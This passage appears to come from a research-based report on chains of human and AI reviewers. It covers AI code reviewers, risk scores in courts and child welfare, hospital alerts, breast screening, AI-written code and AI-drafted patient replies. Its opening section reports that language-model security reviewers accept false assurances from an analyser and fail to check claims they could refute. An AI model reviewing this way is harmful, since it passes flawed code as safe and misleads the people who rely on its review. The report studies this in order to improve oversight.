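Organisations can also ask an AI to do the second check. Unlike a person, it will not make less effort because a colleague is also responsible, but it can still defer to the first reviewer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied language models that look for security flaws in code using notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They compared how the models responded to true and false notes about the same code. Some false notes were assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were alarms that an existing check was missing.

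False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations tested. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

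The model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to do nothing except verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It was usually able to see that an assurance was wrong, but often did not check. (One Alibaba model was an exception and disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.)

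Telling a model to be careful did not work reliably. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 18 points in the first test, but by only about 8 points on new code, a gain that was not statistically significant. It worked better to have the model check each claim in a separate step and then show it which ones the code contradicted. On new code with false assurances, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

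Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so real analysers may mislead models more or less often than this. The models were more easily misled by notes that were favourable to the code, whereas the teachers were more likely to leave an AI's error in place when it was unfavourable to the student, so there is no simple rule that reviewers accept good news or bad news. When an AI checks another tool's output, though, the practical risk is a false "all clear". A second model that receives a note reading "nothing flagged" about a chest X-ray may have less reason to examine the image.

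Using several AI reviewers helps if they miss different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, but all the systems together caught 93, so their misses were only partly correlated. Litvak did not count false alarms, and a pooled list would contain every system's false alarms.

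In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information from a paper rather than inserting a mistake. This matters for decision chains because summaries and handovers also remove information. An AI reviewer would need to see the original output to notice that the note "pneumonia" leaves out a score and a hedge.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, that gave authors and human reviewers an AI review of each paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey does not show how many more errors the conference caught.

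### Should both reviewers see the AI's report?

An organisation with two human reviewers and one AI report has to decide which reviewers see the report. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), analyses this choice for academic journals. The report can help each reviewer review better. But if both read it, they may investigate the same questions and miss the same problems the report missed, so the editor learns less from having two reviewers. Gans shows that giving the report to only one reviewer can be better than giving it to both or to neither.

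The formula from the start of this section shows how that is possible. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of a paper's errors without the report and 20% with it. Suppose also that the misses are unrelated unless both reviewers see the report, in which case ρ is 0.5:

| Who gets the report | Errors that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 9% |
| One reviewer | 6% |
| Both reviewers | 12% |

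The pair does worst when both reviewers have the report, even though each reviewer individually does best with it. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the correlation ρ. If the report raised ρ to only 0.1, giving it to both reviewers would reduce the misses to 5.6%, slightly better than giving it to one.

A journal cannot fully control who uses AI, and two reviewers who each privately consult a chatbot may already share its blind spots. Gans argues that an official AI report could then help if it replaced some of that private use, though giving it to only one reviewer might still be best. Holding the report back until both reviews are in does not fully solve the problem either, because reviewers who know in advance which issues the AI will check may leave those issues to it, much as they might loaf with a human partner.

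Someone who receives two agreeing reviews can also count the same evidence twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists treated an AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own information, and an editor could make the same mistake with two reviews. In the same experiment, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. A second reviewer may likewise help more by having new information, such as the patient's history, than by looking at the same image again.

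Gans proposes a way for journals to test these policies without knowing how good each paper is. A journal could randomly choose whether neither, one or both of the reviewers receive the AI report, and compare how often the reviewers disagree. If they disagreed much less when both had the report, that could mean either that they were repeating its mistakes or that it had helped them both find the same real faults. A hospital running a similar test could separate the two explanations by including some cases where it knew the right answer.

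## What happens when an AI score or alert is escalated?

Many AI systems score every case but raise a flag or alert only for those that score above a threshold the organisation sets. Staff then decide which flags to pass on to a supervisor, an investigator or a senior doctor. The last person in this chain sees a case that software flagged and a colleague chose to escalate, so it looks serious. But how likely it is to be serious depends on how many false alarms the software raised and how many of them the colleague stopped.

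### How a threshold changes a score

From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky's courts gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24 to predict whether they would miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. Judges saw only the labels "low risk" (0 to 5 points), "moderate risk" (6 to 13) or "high risk" (14 to 24), according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). Having no verified means of support added one point, which could move a defendant from 13 points to 14 and put the same "high risk" label on the judge's form as a score of 24.

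A risk score can mislead people even when the screen also shows the probability. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a Colorado child-protection agency whose software rated children from 1 to 20 on the risk that the agency would remove them from home within two years. The scores ranked children against one another, so they were not proportional to the probability of removal. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen displayed the probability in a corner, but staff appear to have discussed only the score. Someone who hears "15 out of 20" could easily imagine a risk several times higher than 14%.

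A flag can also cover people whose own scores are low. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a similar tool flags an entire report of suspected maltreatment if any child named in it scores 18 or more for risk of removal. Scores of 18 to 20 should cover about 15% of children, but *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that 26% of children in its data were in flagged reports. Siblings probably account for some of the difference.

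Whether a person reviews cases below the threshold depends on the workflow. A bail judge sees every defendant, and Allegheny's call screeners handle every report, whatever its score. But a hospital alert system issues no alert when a patient scores below the threshold, so staff may have no reason to look for the condition. If the hospital follows up only the patients who triggered an alert, it can count its false alarms but not the cases it missed.

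### What 585 flags are worth

Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are real. It flags 90 of the real cases (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 (5%). About 15% of the 585 flagged cases are real, a share called the positive predictive value. The other ten real cases are among the 9,415 that the system did not flag.

The positive predictive value is low because real cases are rare. If 10% of the cases were real, 67% of the same system's flags would be correct. A hospital therefore can't assume that a figure from intensive care, where a condition may be common, will apply to an ordinary ward.

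Now suppose the flags go to a reviewer, who passes some of them to a supervisor:

| What the reviewer passes on | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 90% of real flags, 50% of false ones | 81 | About 248 | 25% |
| 90% of real flags, 5% of false ones | 81 | About 25 | 77% |

The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of real flags passed ÷ share of false flags passed)

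Before review, the odds that a flag is real are 90 to 495, or about 0.18. The reviewer who passes half of the false flags multiplies those odds by 1.8, and the one who passes 5% multiplies them by 18. A reviewer who passes 90% of both real and false flags stops about 58 flags and so appears to be filtering them, but leaves the odds unchanged.

When a supervisor reads "confirmed by a reviewer", the chance that the alert is correct could therefore be 15% or 77%, depending on which reviewer confirmed it. If the right policy is to act above 50%, the supervisor should act on one reviewer's confirmations and ask for more evidence on the other's.

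The number of flags a reviewer passes on gives a partial answer. The reviewer in the second row passes on 56% of the flags, or about 329 cases. Only 90 of the original flags were real, so at most 27% of those 329 cases can be real, however skilled the reviewer is. A low pass rate is less informative. The reviewer in the last row passes on 18% of the flags, but a reviewer who picked flags at random could have the same pass rate, and only 15% of the cases they passed on would be real. To tell these two reviewers apart, the organisation has to find out what happened in a sample of cases, including some that the reviewer stopped.

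The 15% in this example is realistic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a widely used hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the threshold tested, 14.5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But the model produced new scores throughout each patient's stay, and when the researchers counted every prediction separately, only about 4% of the alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager who reads the 14.5% figure will therefore think the system is much more accurate than the nurse who answers its alerts does.

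### Why hospital staff ignore alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were false or unimportant. Sepsis alerts produce many false alarms partly because designers tend to accept them in order to miss fewer patients, since delaying treatment can be fatal. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites an estimate that the risk of death from sepsis rises by about 8% for each hour of delay in treatment. The trainee doctors in that study often found the alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found that sepsis alerts were accurate or gave them new information.

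Override rates are best documented for medication alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians in different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large hospital where a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92% of the alerts as clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew and redesigned the system.

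A high override rate is not necessarily a sign of under-reliance. If 92% of 48 alerts are insignificant, about four matter. A clinician who overrides 87% of the alerts dismisses about 42. With perfect judgement, all 42 could be insignificant. But a clinician with the same override rate who dismisses alerts out of habit, without reading them, will also dismiss more than three of the four important ones.

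Some evidence suggests that clinicians override alerts out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians overlook true alerts that could have prevented harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* discusses a study by Slight and colleagues of nurses in UK hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and those who received more alerts may also have worked on busier wards, so the study doesn't establish that the alerts caused these differences.

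Silencing repeated alerts reduces interruptions, but many of the remaining alerts may still be false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* calculated the effect of silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. The total number of alerts fell substantially, but the positive predictive value remained low.

Alert fatigue can keep true alerts from being escalated because they look the same as false ones. A nurse who has answered 24 false alarms may reasonably expect the next one to be false and not call the doctor. The doctor then hears nothing, just as if there had been no alert.

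### Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

Call screeners at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a risk-scoring tool in August 2016. According to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), screeners always have discretion to weigh the score against other information. But the tool labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

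Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had read some information about families as zero, so screeners had seen scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) tested whether staff had followed these wrong scores. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one on the screen.

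The tool changed which reports staff investigated, although the share they investigated was about 45% both before and after it arrived. For reports that the corrected tool would have labelled mandatory, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

Yet screeners often overrode the "mandatory" label. They sent only 66% of the reports that carried it for investigation, even though each exception needed a supervisor's approval. When the label was wrong, they sent 57%. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others.

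The 57% means that staff still investigated most of the families with a mistaken label. Not all of these investigations were errors, because the corrected score is only another prediction from the same model, and the call may have given good grounds to investigate. A later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), repeated the analysis with more robust statistics. It found a slight automation bias where closing a case needed a supervisor's approval, but also that staff still overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

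Screeners could correct the scores because they had other information. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which were accurate even when the score was wrong. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these factors mattered most, and they wondered whether staff hired after the launch would do as well. I expect a manager who received only the word "mandatory" to do much worse.

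The overrides also reduced racial disparities. Stapleton and colleagues estimated that investigating every report the tool rated high-risk would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. In the researchers' first analysis of accuracy, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and staff using it 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the tool was right 48.4% of the time and staff 50.4%. The researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

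### Newer results from child protection

The Allegheny studies examined decisions that staff had already made. Grimon and Mills instead ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in Colorado between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could look up the children's risk scores after hearing the allegation.

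Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.046). Teams with the tool investigated about the same share of high-scoring children as teams without it, and the improvement came from better choices about whom to investigate, made on grounds other than the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to talk more about who was in the family and what had changed recently.

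The agency did not give the scores to the investigators who visited the homes. These investigators discovered injuries in about 6% of the children sent to them by teams without the tool, and the rate was five percentage points higher for teams with it. Because investigators did not know the scores, this is better evidence that the teams chose well than if the investigators had gone looking for harm in children with high scores. (They could have found the scores in the meeting notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of nobody doing so.)

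Scores had a more direct effect in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals there. Supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Reports of further maltreatment fell.

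*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle, in effect setting their own thresholds. When a score conflicted with their judgement, they rarely changed a decision to match it. They usually explained the score away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to the family's past.

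Eiermann (2024) analysed over a million investigations in 121 US counties and found that adopting one of these tools did not reduce the likelihood of later confirmed maltreatment. The results from Colorado and Northampton may therefore depend on how those agencies used the scores.

### Judges who received a recommendation

The best experimental evidence from courts comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge received a risk assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) first reported the trial. The assessment scored a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. It then recommended either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

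Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. Their counts make it possible to work out how often the judge imposed cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's overall agreement with the tool from about 70% to 75%, so the 75% mostly reflects decisions the judge would have made anyway. Even when shown the tool's recommendations, the judge rejected nearly half of those for cash bail.

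When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved with a signature bond, so the court can't count how often cash bail was unnecessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still test whether the recommendation helped, because random assignment gave them two comparable groups of defendants. They estimated the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either rate, and found no significant improvement. Following the tool in every case would have led to worse decisions, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would not have offended. The judge's frequent overrides were therefore reasonable in this court, but the trial involved only one judge.

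Judges elsewhere have also often overridden recommendations. *Judging Risk* reports a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from their pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that sentencing judges changed their practice in response to risk assessments but deviated systematically from the recommendations. The tool produced no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

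### A recommendation can share the blame

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to risk levels, and the courts calculated them the same way afterwards. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

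Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law took effect. The law gave judges no new information about a defendant, so it should not have changed their decisions if they cared only about the prediction. Some of the increase could have come from judges who began considering the risk levels only because the law required it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the threshold between moderate and high risk.

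Albright also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions. Judges can easily see that these people are low-risk without a tool, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright argues that judges became more lenient because a recommendation reduces the blame they face for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever wrote the recommendation. This fits the evidence, but Albright inferred it from the decisions and did not measure blame directly. Judges might also have become more lenient because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes.

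The law had less effect on pretrial release. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The small rise is compatible with Albright's larger effect, because some defendants who benefited from a lenient decision would presumably have paid bail and been released anyway.

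Using interviews and court observations, Esthappan (2025) found in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that judges thought about how a decision would reflect on them. They often deferred to the score when they saw a charge as the result of poverty or addiction and not as a threat to public safety, because a mistake would do little damage to their reputation. Some also used scores to save time in hearings that often lasted less than five minutes.

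### When following a flag is the safe choice

McKay points out that a bail judge's mistakes are usually visible only when the judge is lenient. A released defendant who commits a crime may be in the news, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. A call screener is in a similar position. If the screener closes a report and the child is later injured, there will be a record of the decision. An unnecessary investigation can distress a family, but it is much less likely to end the screener's career.

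This makes it tempting to pass a flag on. Suppose passing it on takes a minute, while stopping it takes ten minutes of written justification and a conversation with a supervisor. A reviewer who thought only about time and blame would pass on all 585 flags from the earlier example, including those that looked false. The supervisor would receive 585 cases marked as reviewed, of which 15% were real, the same as if there had been no reviewer.

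Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a related risk. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest to a failure in an automated system may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. For example, a consultant who prescribes on the basis of a handover note is easier to identify afterwards than the threshold, the software or the missing hedge.

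Elish's idea seems to predict that blame will fall on the last person, while Albright's explanation seems to predict that a recommendation will take some of that blame away. Which happens probably depends largely on who publicly stands behind the recommendation. Kentucky's legislature had written its policy into law, so a judge could point to it. Staff whose organisation tells them to use their own judgement have less protection if they follow a bad score, and they may be criticised if they ignore a score that turns out to be right.

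The frequent overrides in Allegheny and Dane County show that these incentives don't decide every case. Both the screeners and the judge had their own information and were used to making such decisions. In hospitals, the incentives can even favor dismissing an alert, because that may take one click, while acting on it means examining the patient and ordering tests. Requiring a written reason for each override might therefore help where clinicians dismiss drug warnings by habit, but worsen over-reliance where staff already find it easier to pass a flag on.

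Requiring supervisors to approve overrides also determines which mistakes they see. In Allegheny, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a report labelled mandatory, but not to investigate one. Supervisors could therefore catch a screener who wrongly rejected the label, but at that stage they would not notice one who wrongly followed it. An organisation that studies only its overrides will learn almost nothing about over-reliance, though it will learn a good deal about under-reliance.

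## When do people and AI in a chain do better than people alone?

People who review an AI's output can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how often they overrule it when it is wrong and when it is right. The best-documented success is a Swedish breast-screening trial in which radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Evidence from software companies and doctors' inboxes is more mixed, partly because the quality of the final output is harder to judge in those settings.

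### The arithmetic of reviewing an AI

Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer wrongly overrides a share o of its right outputs and corrects a share c of its wrong ones:

accuracy after review = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

If an AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer overrides only 2% of its right outputs and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, accuracy after review is 94.6%, slightly lower than with no review. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 15 of the AI's 50 errors but creates 19 new ones among its 950 right outputs. If the reviewer corrected half of the wrong outputs instead, accuracy would rise to 95.6%.

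Review helps only if c ÷ o is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), so the reviewer has to be more discriminating as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | How many times larger c must be than o |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 85% | 5.7 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

When an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who overrides 2% of its correct outputs lowers accuracy even if they catch all of its errors.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters show how a conscientious reviewer can fail this test. Those with the better AI, which was right about 85% of the time, agreed with it in 74% of cases and were right in 74.4%. If each decision was a simple yes or no, they must have corrected about half of the wrong recommendations (c) and overridden about 22% of the right ones (o). Their c was 2.4 times their o, but it had to be more than 5.7 times as high for them to do better than the AI alone. They still did slightly better than recruiters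 with no AI.

People working with AI can do better than people alone but still do worse than the AI alone. The relevant comparison depends on what else the organisation could do. If the law or the public would not accept a decision by AI alone, the combination only needs to do better than people alone.

The formula also weights all errors equally. If the 15 errors a reviewer fixes are missed cancers and the 19 they create are unnecessary follow-up appointments, most people would want the review despite the lower accuracy.

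Adding a second reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose the first reviewer has raised accuracy to 95.6% by catching the more obvious half of the errors. A second reviewer who catches 30% of the remaining errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the right answers will lower it to 95.0%.

### A screening programme rebuilt around a score

In the part of Sweden where the trial took place, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and the second can see what the first concluded. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which AI determined how many radiologists would read each scan.

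Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the new chain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scans with scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the image without the marks. The AI separately flagged the 1% of scans with the highest risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women with flagged scans for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

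Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what the radiologists found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, known as interval cancers:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
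| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

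The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is a rise from 262 of about 355 cancers to 338 of about 420. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening without AI. Finding them early may spare women harsher treatment later, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm.

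Hernström and colleagues find the results encouraging because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why the new chain may have worked

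The score directed the second radiologist to the scans where a second opinion was most likely to matter. According to Springer Medicine, screening in the interim analysis found cancer in about one in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with only about one in 1,000 of the other women. Women with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group.

This explains how the programme could save work safely, but not how it found more cancers. Under the standard procedure, two readers checked every scan, including those the AI would have scored as 10. Information from the AI therefore probably helped the radiologists find the additional cancers.

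Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's score to influence their judgement, which they call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that a scan comes from a group with many cancers should look harder and be slower to dismiss a faint shadow, while one who knows that cancer is very rare in the group should be slower to recall a healthy woman. In this chain, the score gave radiologists accurate information about how common cancer was, which a bare flag or the word "high-risk" would not have given them.

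The radiologists searched the image themselves before they saw the AI's marks, which resembles commit-first review. But they already knew the AI's overall score, so their first impression was not independent of the AI.

The radiologists also overruled the AI. They were told to recall nearly all women in the top 1%, but they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Following the AI every time would have meant recalling about 400 more. Most of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and they learned from follow-up tests whether the women they had recalled had cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have taught them how far to trust the AI. Detection increased by 20% in the interim analysis and by 29% over the whole trial.

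The comparison group may have made the AI look somewhat better. Its second readers could see the first verdict, and people tend to check less carefully when they can see an earlier one. A programme that already uses blinded double reading might gain less from switching to AI.

The trial tested all of these features together, so how much each contributed is unknown. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. Those studies used different software and put the AI at different points in the chain, and either difference could explain the smaller gain. The trial was also limited to one region, one reading site, one brand of AI and one brand of scanner.

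Studies elsewhere have found similar results, though without random assignment. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after it introduced AI, while the radiologists' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

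None of these studies tested how the AI would have done alone. They show that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it, but not that the radiologists improved on the AI. Results from the top 1% of scans suggest that the radiologists did help, at least by preventing false alarms.

### Twice as many code changes, with less human review

Software companies also have a long-established review chain, in which a developer submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year.

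They reached the target after ten months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, among the 564 developers with enough data. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply cut the same work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and found that AI use accounted for growth of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

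The reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company relied increasingly on automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The company appears to have doubled its output with much less human checking and no loss of quality. If so, many of the earlier reviews may have added little.

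But a reversal only happens if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. Developers can instead fix a fault with another change, or leave clumsy code in place because it works. A security hole may stay hidden for years. If fewer people read the code, fewer can notice its faults, so a weaker review process could even produce fewer reversals.

Bug fixes are a more worrying sign. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no records of what each fix was for, so they could not tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or old faults. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against the first explanation. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

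Human review has also become less thorough elsewhere. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the share of non-AI pull requests with a human review held steady at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per line of code fell by roughly half from early 2024. Tracking only the share reviewed would have missed this decline. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no reviews or comments from anyone else.

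Giving the reviewers AI may not make up for this. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help raised additional minor issues but found no additional serious defects. In the formula, c would rise only for minor errors.

### Doctors who sent the AI's draft

Doctors in many health systems now receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. The doctor is the last check before the patient reads the reply and perhaps acts on it.

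Biro and colleagues tested this check in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 simulated patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors on average missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four.

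Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four faulty AI drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors caught that error. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

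This was a poor result for patient safety, but it does not show that review made the drafts worse. Fourteen of the 18 drafts (78%) had no planted error. If the doctors left those intact and caught a third of the others, about 85% of the replies they sent were sound. The experiment had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so it cannot show whether doctors would have recognised the child's illness without a misleading draft.

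A doctor who catches only a third of serious errors is a weak defence against rare but deadly ones. The risk to patients depends on how often real drafts contain such errors. If one in 100 did, about seven of every 1,000 replies would go out with a serious error at that catch rate.

In everyday use, clinicians seem to rely on the drafts much less. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, but only about a quarter of all the replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

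One Dutch patient asked about a stool test after a norovirus infection. The draft recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician wrote a new reply that named the test, advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. The draft did not mention why the patient needed the test, but the clinician seems to have known.

The low reliance also limits the benefit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live trials, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, but reviewing and editing could cancel out the saving. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient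 portal replies* describes a Dartmouth-led 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which also concluded that drafts could add to the editing work in some cases.

Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking, though. A doctor may rewrite a reply to make it warmer without checking whether "stomach bug" is the right diagnosis.

Doctors appear to do better when they review notes of their own consultations. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room remembers what the patient said, and a misheard word often looks odd on the page. Omissions are still hard to catch because the doctor has to remember what is missing. In one simulation, editing took an average of four and a half minutes per note, which would add up to 90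 minutes a day for a doctor with 20 patients.

### When the combination beats both

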